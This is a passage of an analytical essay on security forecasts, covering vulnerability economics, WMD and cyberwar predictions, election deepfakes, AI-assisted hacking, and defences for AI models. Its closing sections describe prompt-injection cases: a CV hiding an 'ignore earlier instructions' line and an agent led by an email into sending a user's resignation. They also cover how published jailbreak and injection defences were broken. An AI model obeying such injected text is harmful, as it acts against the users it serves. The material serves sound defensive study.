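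This was Rescorla's worry, but the numbers in his formula have changed. If automatic updates cut the public harm in the earlier example from $10 million to $500,000, reporting a flaw is worthwhile once the chance of rediscovery is above 33 per cent, rather than 91 per cent. That chance has probably risen too, since many people now search the same programs with similar models. About a third of the Linux flaws OpenAI found were already under public discussion, according to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026). That share is only a rough guide to how often attackers would find the same flaw, but it is far above the tiny chance Rescorla thought possible. For software that updates itself, the case for finding and reporting flaws is much stronger than it was in 2004. It is weaker for devices that rarely receive patches.

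### What would show that flaws are running out

Ozment and Schechter had no measure of the effort spent looking for flaws. AI searches provide one, because each has a dollar cost. OpenAI's Linux run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per confirmed flaw. If someone repeated it every few months with the best current model, and the cost per flaw kept rising even as models improved, the supply of flaws would almost certainly be shrinking. If the cost stayed low but fewer flaws were reported, that would show only that people were searching less.

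Another way to estimate the number of flaws comes from biology. To count the fish in a lake, researchers catch 100, mark them and put them back. If they later catch 80 and 40 are marked, half the fish in the lake are probably marked, so it holds about 200. Similarly, two teams could search the same version of Firefox without sharing results. If one found 100 flaws, the other found 80, and 40 were the same, there would be about 200 in all and 60 left to find. If only 4 were the same, there would be about 2,000 in all. The estimate is too low when both teams tend to find the same easy flaws, as two similar AI models might. This method can't be used on the Mozilla and OpenAI results, because Mozilla had already fixed the April flaws by the time OpenAI's were announced, and the two did not search the same version.

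The age of each flaw would also help, because in a program that is running out of flaws, searchers find fewer and fewer old ones, and most of what remains is in recent code. Mozilla said in May that it planned to have AI check every change before adding it to Firefox. If this works, new flaws should also become rare. But if AI also greatly increases the amount of new code, as Mozilla warns in a footnote, the number of flaws could grow even as each line becomes safer.

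None of these measures shows whether attackers are worse off. The price of a working attack may be the best evidence of that. Schechter proposed in 2002 that the market price of a new flaw would measure how much work it takes to find one. If Mozilla is right, the price of an attack on Firefox should rise until hardly anyone offers one for sale, and investigators should find fewer and fewer attackers using zero-days against Firefox users.

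None of these predictions had a deadline. Anderson predicted in 2001 that even an attacker with modest resources could break any large and complex system. As of December 2026, this was true of most software but not of the best-defended products, such as iPhones, where an attack can cost millions of dollars. He did not say how frequent or harmful such attacks would be. Rescorla suggested in 2004 that finding and fixing flaws might not reduce the supply. Evidence from OpenBSD and Android suggests that it can, but its effect on the frequency and harm of attacks is unknown. Mozilla claimed in April 2026 that defenders could find every flaw and had a chance to win decisively. It is still unclear whether they can, and how the frequency and harm of attacks would change.

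## Forecasts of mass attack: terrorism, cyberwar, election fakes and AI-assisted hacking

In some of the most alarming security forecasts, experts have assumed that attackers who can do great damage soon will. This overlooks the attackers' decision to act. A flaw in Firefox, for example, harms nobody until someone decides to use it. Experts have argued this way about terrorists, hostile states, political propagandists and, most recently, criminals with AI.

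### A forecast with a deadline of 2013

In December 2008, the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, which the US Congress had set up, published *World at Risk*. The report called it "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, unless the world acted decisively and urgently. The commission thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one.

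The commission's chairman, former senator Bob Graham, said its members had deliberated for six months and interviewed more than 250 people, according to Government Technology. But the report never explained how the interviews led to a probability above one half, as the Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* pointed out a week after the report's release. The commission's January 2010 report card called the assessment unanimous, although one member, Henry Sokolski, had criticised the prediction, according to the Arms Control Association. ASIS's *Nuclear Threat* (2009) reported that several experts at a counterterrorism conference also doubted that the risk was so high.

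The deadline passed without such an attack. Sarin gas killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, but Western governments blamed the Syrian army. That April, someone posted letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama and a senator, but nobody was hurt. Two brothers bombed the Boston Marathon the same month. Prosecutors charged the surviving brother with using a weapon of mass destruction, but American criminal law applies that term even to ordinary bombs, and the commission was worried about far worse attacks.

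One reason the attack didn't come is that most terrorist groups can get the deaths and publicity they want with guns and ordinary explosives. Days before the commission published its report, ten gunmen killed 166 people in Mumbai and held the world's attention for three days.

Lack of skill has also limited attacks. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, yet its attempts at biological attack in the early 1990s killed nobody. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people, far fewer than it could have. The FBI concluded that a US Army scientist sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, but few people have both that kind of training and the desire to kill strangers.

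Luck may have helped as well. This is the hardest explanation to check, because the public doesn't hear about every plot that nearly worked.

The commission forecast an attack "unless" the world acted decisively, so it could also argue that the world did act. In 2010, dozens of governments promised to secure their nuclear material. But in its report card that January, the commission gave the US government an F for its preparations against a biological attack, which it considered more likely than a nuclear one. Such a forecast is hard to refute when nobody has said how much action would be enough.

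### What a single miss can show

Even without the condition, one miss doesn't refute a 60 per cent forecast, because events given that chance should fail to happen four times in ten. Suppose that before 2008 someone found the commission's 60 per cent estimate and a sceptic's 5 per cent estimate equally believable. Five years without an attack had a 40 per cent chance if the commission was right and a 95 per cent chance if the sceptic was. Afterwards, this person's confidence in the sceptic should rise only from 50 per cent to 70 per cent (95 ÷ 135).

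A longer period gives a stronger test of the forecast. A 50 per cent chance over five years is about 13 per cent a year. If the risk had stayed at that level, the chance of going 18 years without an attack, to December 2026, would have been about 8 per cent. No terrorist is publicly known to have killed large numbers of people with a nuclear or biological weapon in that time. The Islamic State did use chemical weapons in Syria and Iraq from about 2015, but they killed far fewer people than its guns and bombs. The commission's estimate was therefore probably much too high for the attacks it feared most, although it never claimed that the risk would stay the same after 2013.

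### The cyber Pearl Harbor

On 11 October 2012 Leon Panetta, the US defence secretary, warned business leaders in New York of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", which he described as "an attack that would cause physical destruction and the loss of life". He said hackers might derail trains, contaminate water supplies or black out large parts of the country. The security writer Winn Schwartau had already warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1991. Panetta wanted Congress to pass a cybersecurity bill that had stalled in the Senate that summer. He said only that such an attack could happen and gave no date or probability, so strictly speaking his warning could not be proved wrong.

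The political scientist Thomas Rid had made the opposite forecast a few months earlier, in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012). He argued that no cyberattack so far had been an act of war, and expected states to keep using hacking for spying, sabotage and subversion.

Events since then fit Rid's forecast better. Hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for several hours in December 2015, and to part of Kyiv for about an hour a year later. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led the American company Colonial Pipeline to shut its main fuel pipeline for days, and petrol stations along the East Coast ran dry. NotPetya cost far more than any of these attacks. None of them killed people in large numbers, though some cyberattacks have probably contributed to individual deaths. After a ransomware attack on a London blood-testing company in 2024, King's College Hospital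 found that a long wait for a test result was among the factors in a patient's death.

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told Computer Weekly that there had been "a lot of hype" about ever worse catastrophes, though he admitted the hype made big businesses take notice.

The means for a major cyberattack do seem to exist. In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some US infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to prepare for sabotage in a future conflict. A government with such access has good reasons not to use it in peacetime, since an attack would invite retaliation and reveal how the hackers got in. Those reasons might no longer apply in a war, so the lack of a disaster since 2012 is weak evidence of what would happen during a war.

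Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 provided some evidence about hacking in wartime. Many commentators expected hackers to cripple Ukraine's power, communications and government at the start of the war, and Keith Alexander, a former head of the NSA, warned that cyber warfare there threatened the whole global system. About two weeks before the invasion, Maschmeyer and Kostyuk's *There Is No Cyber 'Shock and Awe'* argued instead that hacking operations can rarely be fast, powerful and controllable at once. The power cuts that hackers caused in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 had taken many months to prepare and lasted only a few hours, so an army that needs to disable a power station by a set date will usually do better with a missile.

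Russia did launch cyberattacks against Ukraine. About an hour before Russian troops crossed the border, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on the satellite company Viasat's network, including some that the Ukrainian military relied on. A Ukrainian official first called this a huge loss of communications, then explained that the army had mainly used other lines. Russian hackers also used several programs to wipe data from Ukrainian computers. In December 2023, an attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, left about 24 million customers without service, some of them for days.

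Researchers disagreed about the early months of the war. Two NATO officials, David Cattler and Daniel Black, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in April 2022 that cyber operations had been Russia's biggest military success so far. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, concluded in December 2022 that destructive cyberattacks may have helped the initial invasion modestly and had done negligible damage since. Cattler and Black judged mainly by the number of Russian attacks, while Bateman looked at their effect on the war. The evidence on that effect favors Bateman, because Ukraine's government and army kept working, and missiles and drones did most of the damage to its power grid. However, Ukraine had reasons to hide successful attacks, and nobody outside the two governments knows how much Russian spying helped aim the missiles.

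### Fakes in the elections of 2024

More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024, about a year after tools for making convincing fake voices and pictures had become cheap. In December 2023 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni told the Associated Press that he expected "a tsunami of misinformation," though he said he couldn't prove it and hoped to be wrong. In a World Economic Forum survey published the following month, about 1,500 experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most serious global risk of the next two years.

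In January 2024, thousands of Democrats in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. This early case seemed to confirm fears about election fakes, but Biden won the primary easily, and regulators fined the political consultant responsible $6 million.

Few cases like it followed. Sam Stockwell and colleagues at Britain's Alan Turing Institute looked at 112 national elections held since January 2023 and found signs of AI interference in 19. They then found 16 widely spread AI fakes in Britain's July 2024 general election and 11 in that summer's European and French elections combined. In November they reported no evidence that AI fakes had measurably changed the American presidential election result, but warned that there was little data on how such material affects voters.

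Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined all 78 cases of AI use in a database that *WIRED* magazine compiled from elections around the world. In 39 of them, nobody was trying to deceive. Venezuelan journalists, for instance, used AI-generated presenters so that the government couldn't identify and punish them. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made most of the deceptive content cheaply without AI, by editing a video or putting a false caption on an old photograph. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its services during major elections that year.

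These counts probably miss some fakes. Journalists and researchers can't see most private messages, and a fake that nobody recognises never enters a database. Meta also had an interest in reporting a low figure. But a "tsunami" should have been visible in public, and sources with different interests found nothing close to one.

The researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had predicted this in October 2023, when they argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. They wrote that anyone could already spread a falsehood cheaply, and that its effect was limited by how many people wanted to read it. If so, cheaper production doesn't change much. Most people see little misinformation, and those who seek it out tend to believe it already.

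Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the country's presidential election in December 2024, after intelligence reports of a covert TikTok campaign for the candidate who came first. The main suspicion concerned hidden payments and networks of accounts, and the scandal did not depend on convincing fakes.

The counts also reflect the tools of 2024, which have since improved a great deal. A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She still won with 63 per cent of the vote, but a fake like that could matter in a close race. The 2024 figures can't show how often anyone tried something similar in the American midterms of November 2026.

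### The NCSC's warning about AI

The fourth forecast is about AI-assisted hacking, and the NCSC has made several versions of it. An earlier assessment predicted that by 2027 AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known flaws and so increase attacks on systems without the latest patches. British intelligence assessments use that phrase for a probability of at least 95 per cent, which makes the forecast much easier to score than Panetta's.

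On 21 September 2026 Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explained why he thought AI would help attackers more than defenders. His post, *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), starts from the researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), by the journalist Alexander Martin, describes Chismon's two reasons.

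First, attackers can tell whether a break-in has worked, so an AI agent can try something, see the result and try again. Defenders often have no such signal, because a network that shows no sign of an attack may still contain an intruder.

The second is how much harm a mistake can do. An attacker usually loses very little when an attack fails, but a defender works on systems that a business is using. If an AI agent installs a bad patch or blocks the wrong connection, it can cause the disruption it was supposed to prevent, so a person has to approve each step. Chismon wrote that some company directors would see little difference between disruption caused by an attacker and disruption caused by a defender, except that they can't complain to the attacker.

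A faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed millions of computers in 2024 illustrates Chismon's argument well. The argument is weaker for software developers, because they can test a patch before anyone depends on it. This may be why AI has already helped Mozilla fix hundreds of flaws, while companies that run the software are slower to hand their defence over to AI.

When Chismon wrote, there was no sign yet of a rise in attacks. Software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, when the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform hacking within months. But Martin noted in his article on Chismon's post that nobody had observed attacks growing at a comparable rate. Nationally significant incidents in Britain had also been roughly steady earlier in the year, at four a week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling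 four major incidents a week* (2026).

### The figures for autumn 2026

The clearest numbers come from Japan, where businesses report leaks of personal data to a national commission. The daily averages below are calculated from the number of reports of unauthorised access given in Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

| Period | Reports | Average per day |
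|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 |

The rate in early October was five times that of September and 15 times that of the previous year. The figures exclude banks and telephone companies, so the true numbers are higher. But they are counts of reports, and several companies may report the same break-in at a shared supplier. Xinhua doesn't mention AI, but *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com, attributes many of the attacks to AI tools.

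On 3 November, Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's NCSC, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of newly discovered flaws. On 24 November the agency announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The passages quoted in news reports gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large a rise it meant.

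Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reports that 16 security companies surveyed by Reuters saw breaches increase by between 30 and 100 per cent. Kobie also writes that breaches have doubled, but this is true only at the top of that range. Some of the companies were so busy that they turned victims away. One of them, the Israeli firm Sygnia, reached its limit on 29 October, when a client in Asia reported a breach, according to Satter (2026), in *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*. Security companies gain from alarm about breaches, but those that turn customers away are giving up money, which makes their accounts more believable.

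All three sources indicate a rise, so one almost certainly happened. It is less clear how much of it AI caused, because attackers may also have learned from the record number of patches, and victims may have become quicker to report attacks after so many warnings. The best evidence that AI contributed comes from investigations of individual cases. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. The British prime minister said that attackers had used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions, and Canada's government said that attackers had used it against government systems there.

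*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC stressed how ordinary the attacks were. None of the weaknesses was new, and the tools gave attackers nothing that a typical criminal couldn't already get. AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but also noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least until someone designs a stealthier tool. Good standard practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. Anderson's 1972 panel would have recognised the situation, since the attackers are finding weaknesses that owners knew about, or should have, and left alone because repairs were expensive.

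AI hacking tools are still improving. On 1 December the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that the UK government's AI Security Institute had built. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours. Most British businesses in the survey that Murphy and Stone cite had no policy of installing patches even within two weeks.

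### Who gains in the long run

The NCSC's annual report of 3 November also predicted that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own their systems, can monitor and change them, and decide what counts as normal behaviour. The report said defenders would have to invest to realise this advantage. Its prediction is compatible with Chismon's post, which described the present, when companies can't yet trust AI to act alone on their networks.

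It also contained a forecast that people will be able to score. The agency considered it "highly likely" (80 to 90 per cent in British usage) that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure in Britain by 2028. The agency dropped the probability from the headline of its announcement, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), which said that Britain was "facing" such attacks within two years. Similarly, in 2008 Government Technology quoted Graham as calling a terrorist attack simply "likely".

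Galina Antova made a bolder forecast in mid-November, saying that advances in AI would probably be able to give defenders a "permanent advantage" within 12 to 18 months (Alspach, 2026, *AI Could Give Defenders The 'Permanent Advantage' Within 18 Months*). She said this depended on how much organisations invest. Antova runs Kai, a start-up that sells AI agents for defence and announced $125 million of funding in March, so she profits if customers believe her. The forecast period ends in May 2028 at the latest. It will then be possible to check whether defenders are ahead, but not whether their lead is permanent.

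Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, expects a similar outcome but a harder transition. He compares the coming years to a forest fire, which does widespread damage but burns off the undergrowth that made it dangerous. Organisations that fix their old weaknesses, before an attack or after one, may end up safer than they are now.

There is little experimental evidence about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had AI agents play 23 hacking matches of 15 minutes. In each match, two teams received identical computers with deliberate flaws. One agent on each team tried to break into the other team's computer while a second repaired its own team's.

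| Result | Teams (out of 46) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking agent got in | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defending agent repaired at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| ... and kept the service fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| ... and the other team never got in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders appear far ahead of attackers if a single repair counts as success. But Balassone and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two sides when defenders also had to keep the service running, as a real company must. More than half of the agents that repaired a flaw failed to keep the service fully available. These results support Chismon's point that mistakes have serious consequences for defenders.

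These results do not show that attack and defence are equal. With only 46 teams, the gap between 28.3 and 15.2 per cent is compatible with anything from a slight lead for defenders to a 30-point lead for attackers. The comparison also tightened the standard for success for defenders but not for attackers, who needed only a first foothold. Only one of the 46 teams took full control of its opponent's computer. Defenders realistically started with full control of their own machines and attackers with only an address, but 15 minutes is very little time for either. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025 that newer ones have long surpassed. The study is useful mainly because it shows that the result can change with the definition of a successful defence.

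### The danger of checking too early

The NCSC's warning looked exaggerated against the evidence available on 22 September. Two months later the agency reported a marked rise that it said had begun in September. The attacks may have begun before they appeared in the figures, because victims need time to notice a break-in and more time to report it. Criminals also need time to adopt a new method, and took about ten years to use SQL injection widely after Forristal described it.

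Checking a forecast early can also make it look more accurate than it is. In January 2003 the Slammer worm seemed to prove that fast worms would become a standard weapon, but within two years they had faded. The attacks of October 2026 could fade too if companies fix the weaknesses that AI agents are finding.

A deadline makes a forecast easier to check because everyone knows in advance when to look. Without one, checking the forecast requires estimating how long attackers would need to act on the new opportunity and how long the results would take to appear in the data. Allowing for these delays can't excuse a forecast forever. The lack of a visible rise in attacks when the NCSC gave its warning was no reason to dismiss it, but 18 years without a mass-casualty biological or nuclear attack is good evidence that the 2008 commission overestimated the risk.

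That commission predicted that a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction was more likely than not by the end of 2013. Such an attack was possible, but none happened. The forecast was therefore wrong about frequency and harm, though one miss can't refute a probability. In 2012 Panetta warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" but set no deadline. By December 2026 hackers had shown that they could cause physical disruption, but no attack had come close to the harm he described, and even smaller disruptive attacks were rare. Forecasts in early 2022 that cyber operations would be decisive in Ukraine were right that attacks were possible and frequent, but wrong about how much harm they would do.

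Etzioni predicted in December 2023 that a tsunami of misinformation would hit the 2024 elections. AI fakes proved possible, but they were infrequent and did no measurable harm to the results. In September 2026, the NCSC warned that AI-enabled attacks would grow, but gave no firm deadline. By December, these attacks had proved possible and become more frequent, but their total harm was still unknown. Antova predicted in November 2026 that defenders could gain a permanent advantage by May 2028 at the latest. That prediction is still unresolved on possibility, frequency and total harm.

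## Defences for AI models: altered images and prompt injection

For more than a decade, researchers have tried to protect image-recognition models from images altered to fool them, and since 2022 they have tried to protect language models from prompt injection. In both fields, designers have announced defences that stopped nearly every attack in their own tests, and other researchers have then broken most of the defences they examined.

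### Pictures that fool a classifier

In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that a person would see no difference. An image classifier, a program that labels pictures, had recognised the panda in the original but labelled the altered version a gibbon, with 99 per cent confidence. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. Tiny changes to all of the many thousands of numbers that make up a photograph can add up to a large change in the classifier's result.

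One defence was a filter to detect altered pictures. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors from the first seven papers on the subject. One detector caught 98.5 per cent of altered pictures of handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know it was there. When the attacker did know, every attack succeeded with changes only about 10 per cent larger. Against an informed attacker, five of the ten detectors added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only with simple pictures.

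*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that combining weak detectors was not significantly better than using them individually. A series of defences works well if an attack that passes one is still likely to fail at the next, but images designed to get past one detector often got past others too.

Other designers tried to make the classifier itself harder to fool. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed that their defences would withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier. Seven mostly hindered the usual method of searching for adversarial examples and left the classifier about as easy to fool as before. Athalye and colleagues changed the method and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

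Designers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks before publishing. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost none did so in 2017, a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences and broke all of them. The designers' tests had been too weak, often because they reused an attack tailored to an earlier defence. The researchers showed the designers their results, and all who replied agreed that the attacks worked.

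### What survived

The two defences that Athalye and colleagues did not break both used adversarial training. The designers repeatedly altered pictures to fool the classifier, then trained it on those pictures until it labelled them correctly. The better defence, by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues, was tested on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Its classifier labelled 47 per cent of attacked pictures correctly when the attacker could change each colour value by up to about 3 per cent of its range. An ordinary classifier labels about 95 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but almost none of the attacked ones.

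Later teams used bigger models and more training data. By the end of 2024, the best published figure for the same test had reached roughly 75 per cent, so an attacker could still fool the best classifier with about one picture in four. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues projected that year that the figure would level off near 90 per cent. They estimated that people would do no better, because some changes make it unclear what the picture shows.

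Athalye and colleagues left out two defences that came with mathematical proofs. These are called certified defences, and the best known is randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues (not the Cohen who wrote about viruses) analysed in 2019. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and uses the label that the classifier gives most often. If that label wins by a wide margin, a small change to the picture can't alter the result. The size of change that the label is sure to withstand is at least

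guaranteed size = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the amount of noise, *p* is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ is 0.25 and 97.7 per cent of copies get the same label, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 2 and the guaranteed size is 0.5. At that size, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed the correct label for 49 per cent of test pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

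No new attack can overturn this result, except for a tiny chance that the guarantee is wrong. That chance remains because the defender can test only a sample of noisy copies. But the guarantee covers only small changes. A change of size 0.5, spread evenly over a typical ImageNet picture, alters each colour value by about a third of a step on a 255-step brightness scale. The proof does not cover rotating the picture or putting a sticker on the object.

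There is little public evidence that criminals use invisible changes to pictures. Justin Gilmer and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that real attackers seldom need to keep their changes so small. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. These studies therefore provide plenty of evidence about whether attacks are possible, but almost none about how often they happen.

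### An instruction hidden in a CV

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, an official at Britain's NCSC, gives an example of prompt injection. A recruiter asks an AI model whether a CV meets the requirements for a job. The candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for an interview. If the model complies, it has treated part of the CV as an instruction.

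This is an indirect injection, because the candidate only wrote something that the model would later read and never had access to the recruiter's system. In a direct injection, the person using the model types the text meant to override its instructions. Indirect injection matters more for agents, which read web pages and emails written by strangers and can send messages or spend money.

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. The developer's instructions, the recruiter's question and the candidate's CV all reach it as a single sequence of tokens. Language models have nothing like the parameterised queries that protect databases. The developer can put labels around the CV and train the model to ignore instructions inside them, but the labels are just more text, and the CV still affects the model's predictions.

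### The case that it cannot be fully solved

David C concluded from this that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection attacks can be". A filter for known phrases fails because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Better labels and training make attacks harder, but developers are using them to add a distinction that the model itself does not have. He advised buyers to be wary of any product advertised as stopping prompt injection.

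David C's engineering argument is not a proof, but it gives good reason to doubt that developers can completely separate instructions from data inside present language models. It leaves open the possibility that a different kind of model could handle the two separately, or that rules outside the model could limit what it can do. He recommends such rules, and says that people should not use a language model at all where they can't accept the remaining risk.

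Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) said that prompt injection, much like online scams, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type for its user. OpenAI had trained an automated attacker to look for weaknesses in Atlas. In one test, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a malicious email in the user's inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

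OpenAI's admission is more believable because it was selling the product whose weakness it described. The analogy with scams suggests that attackers will keep adapting, but it doesn't show that they must succeed. OpenAI called guarantees that hold every time "challenging", not impossible, and expected its defences to reduce the risk in practice.

There are also mathematical arguments, but each rules out something fairly specific. Reasoning like Cohen's proof about viruses rules out a perfect filter, but not a useful one. In 2023 Yotam Wolf and colleagues proved, within their mathematical framework, that if a model has any chance of behaving in some way, there is a text that makes it likely to do so.

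Suppose a model behaves like a mixture of a good model and a bad one, with a weight of 1 in 100,000 on the bad one. Suppose also that the bad model is twice as likely as the good one to produce each sentence in some text. Each sentence then doubles the odds that the model continues like the bad one. After 17 sentences, the odds have grown by a factor of 131,072, so bad behaviour is slightly more likely than good.

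If training has only made a model's bad behaviour rare, this rules out a guarantee that the model will behave well however long the text it is given. It doesn't show that an attacker can find a text that works, or fit one into an email of limited length. It also doesn't apply to an agent if a separate program blocks the payment its model requests.

### Twelve more defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) repeated the earlier exercise for language models. They tested twelve published defences, some against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its maker's rules, and the rest against prompt injection. They got past all twelve, with success rates above 90 per cent for most. The designers of most of the defences had reported rates close to zero.

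| Year | What the defences protected | Tested | Broken at least partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | image classifiers, by detecting altered pictures | 10 | 10 |
| 2018 | image classifiers | 9 | 7 |
| 2020 | image classifiers | 13 | 13 |
| 2025 | language models | 12 | 12 |
| Total | | 44 | 42 |

This is a rate of 95 per cent, compared with about half for the post-quantum ciphers that Bernstein counted. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because Bernstein counted every entry in a contest, while these researchers chose which defences to test. The four studies are also not independent, because Nicholas Carlini took part in all of them. The 2018 study left out certified defences, which would probably have survived. However, Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defence they originally picked, whether or not it held, and they picked only work that had passed peer review.

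A new defence of this kind is therefore very likely to fail against a determined expert, even if its designers tested it with adaptive attacks. It may still stop an attacker with less time or skill.

### Lower success rates in new models

AI companies now publish how often prompt injection succeeds in tests of their models. In February 2026, attackers failed in all 200 attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted programming task, according to VentureBeat. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases, or 57.1 per cent with extra safeguards.

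If each attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly have succeeded within 25 attempts. The actual success rate after 200 attempts was much lower, though still above half, so the model evidently resisted in some situations no matter how often the attacker tried. The model's safety depended mainly on what it was doing and how many attempts the attacker had.

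Later models did better, though the tests differ. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's figures for August 2026, when about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks and 3.77 per cent of indirect ones succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. The October results for its successor, given in Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, work out at 0.01 per cent for direct attacks and 2.87 per cent for indirect ones. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection test run by an outside company, Gray Swan.

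At a rate of 2.87 per cent, an agent would obey about 29 of every 1,000 malicious messages like those in the test. The rate doesn't measure the share of users who will be harmed, because most messages are harmless and many successful injections would do little damage. But someone who sends a million malicious emails could still expect thousands of successes, unless the email provider blocks them first.

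These rates also depend on who does the attacking. OpenAI found that its automated tester, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded in 13 per cent. A company that had used only the human testers would have thought the model far safer than it was. (In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues had written that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning by hand. That now looks too strong, at least for language models.)

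OpenAI trains its models to resist the attacks that its automated attackers find. A low success rate for these attackers may partly reflect that training, and an outside attacker with a different approach might succeed more often. Results from outside companies such as Gray Swan are therefore useful.

### Training on a larger collection of attacks

Training on known attacks is one of the main ways companies have lowered these rates. In *PIPETTE* (November 2026), He, Wang and colleagues tested whether training on a larger collection of attacks produces a safer agent. They used two automated tools to attack two small models on 560 practice tasks, and kept every attack that worked. They then trained each model on each tool's collection in two ways: by having it imitate correct behaviour, and by rewarding it when it completed the user's task and ignored the injection.

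The more successful tool found 7,132 working attacks against Alibaba's Qwen model, and the other found 4,282. Against Meta's Llama, the numbers were 1,783 and 1,671. He and his colleagues then attacked the trained agents on 40 new tasks, using three methods not used in their training. The table shows how many tasks the most successful of the three hijacked.

| Model and training | Smaller collection | Larger collection |
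|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rewards | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama, rewards | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

The larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons. The probable reason, according to *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026), is that once a tool finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it in different words. Both tools try to vary their attacks, but they measure variety by wording, so one of them met its variety target by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of these rewordings therefore learns to resist only a few tricks.

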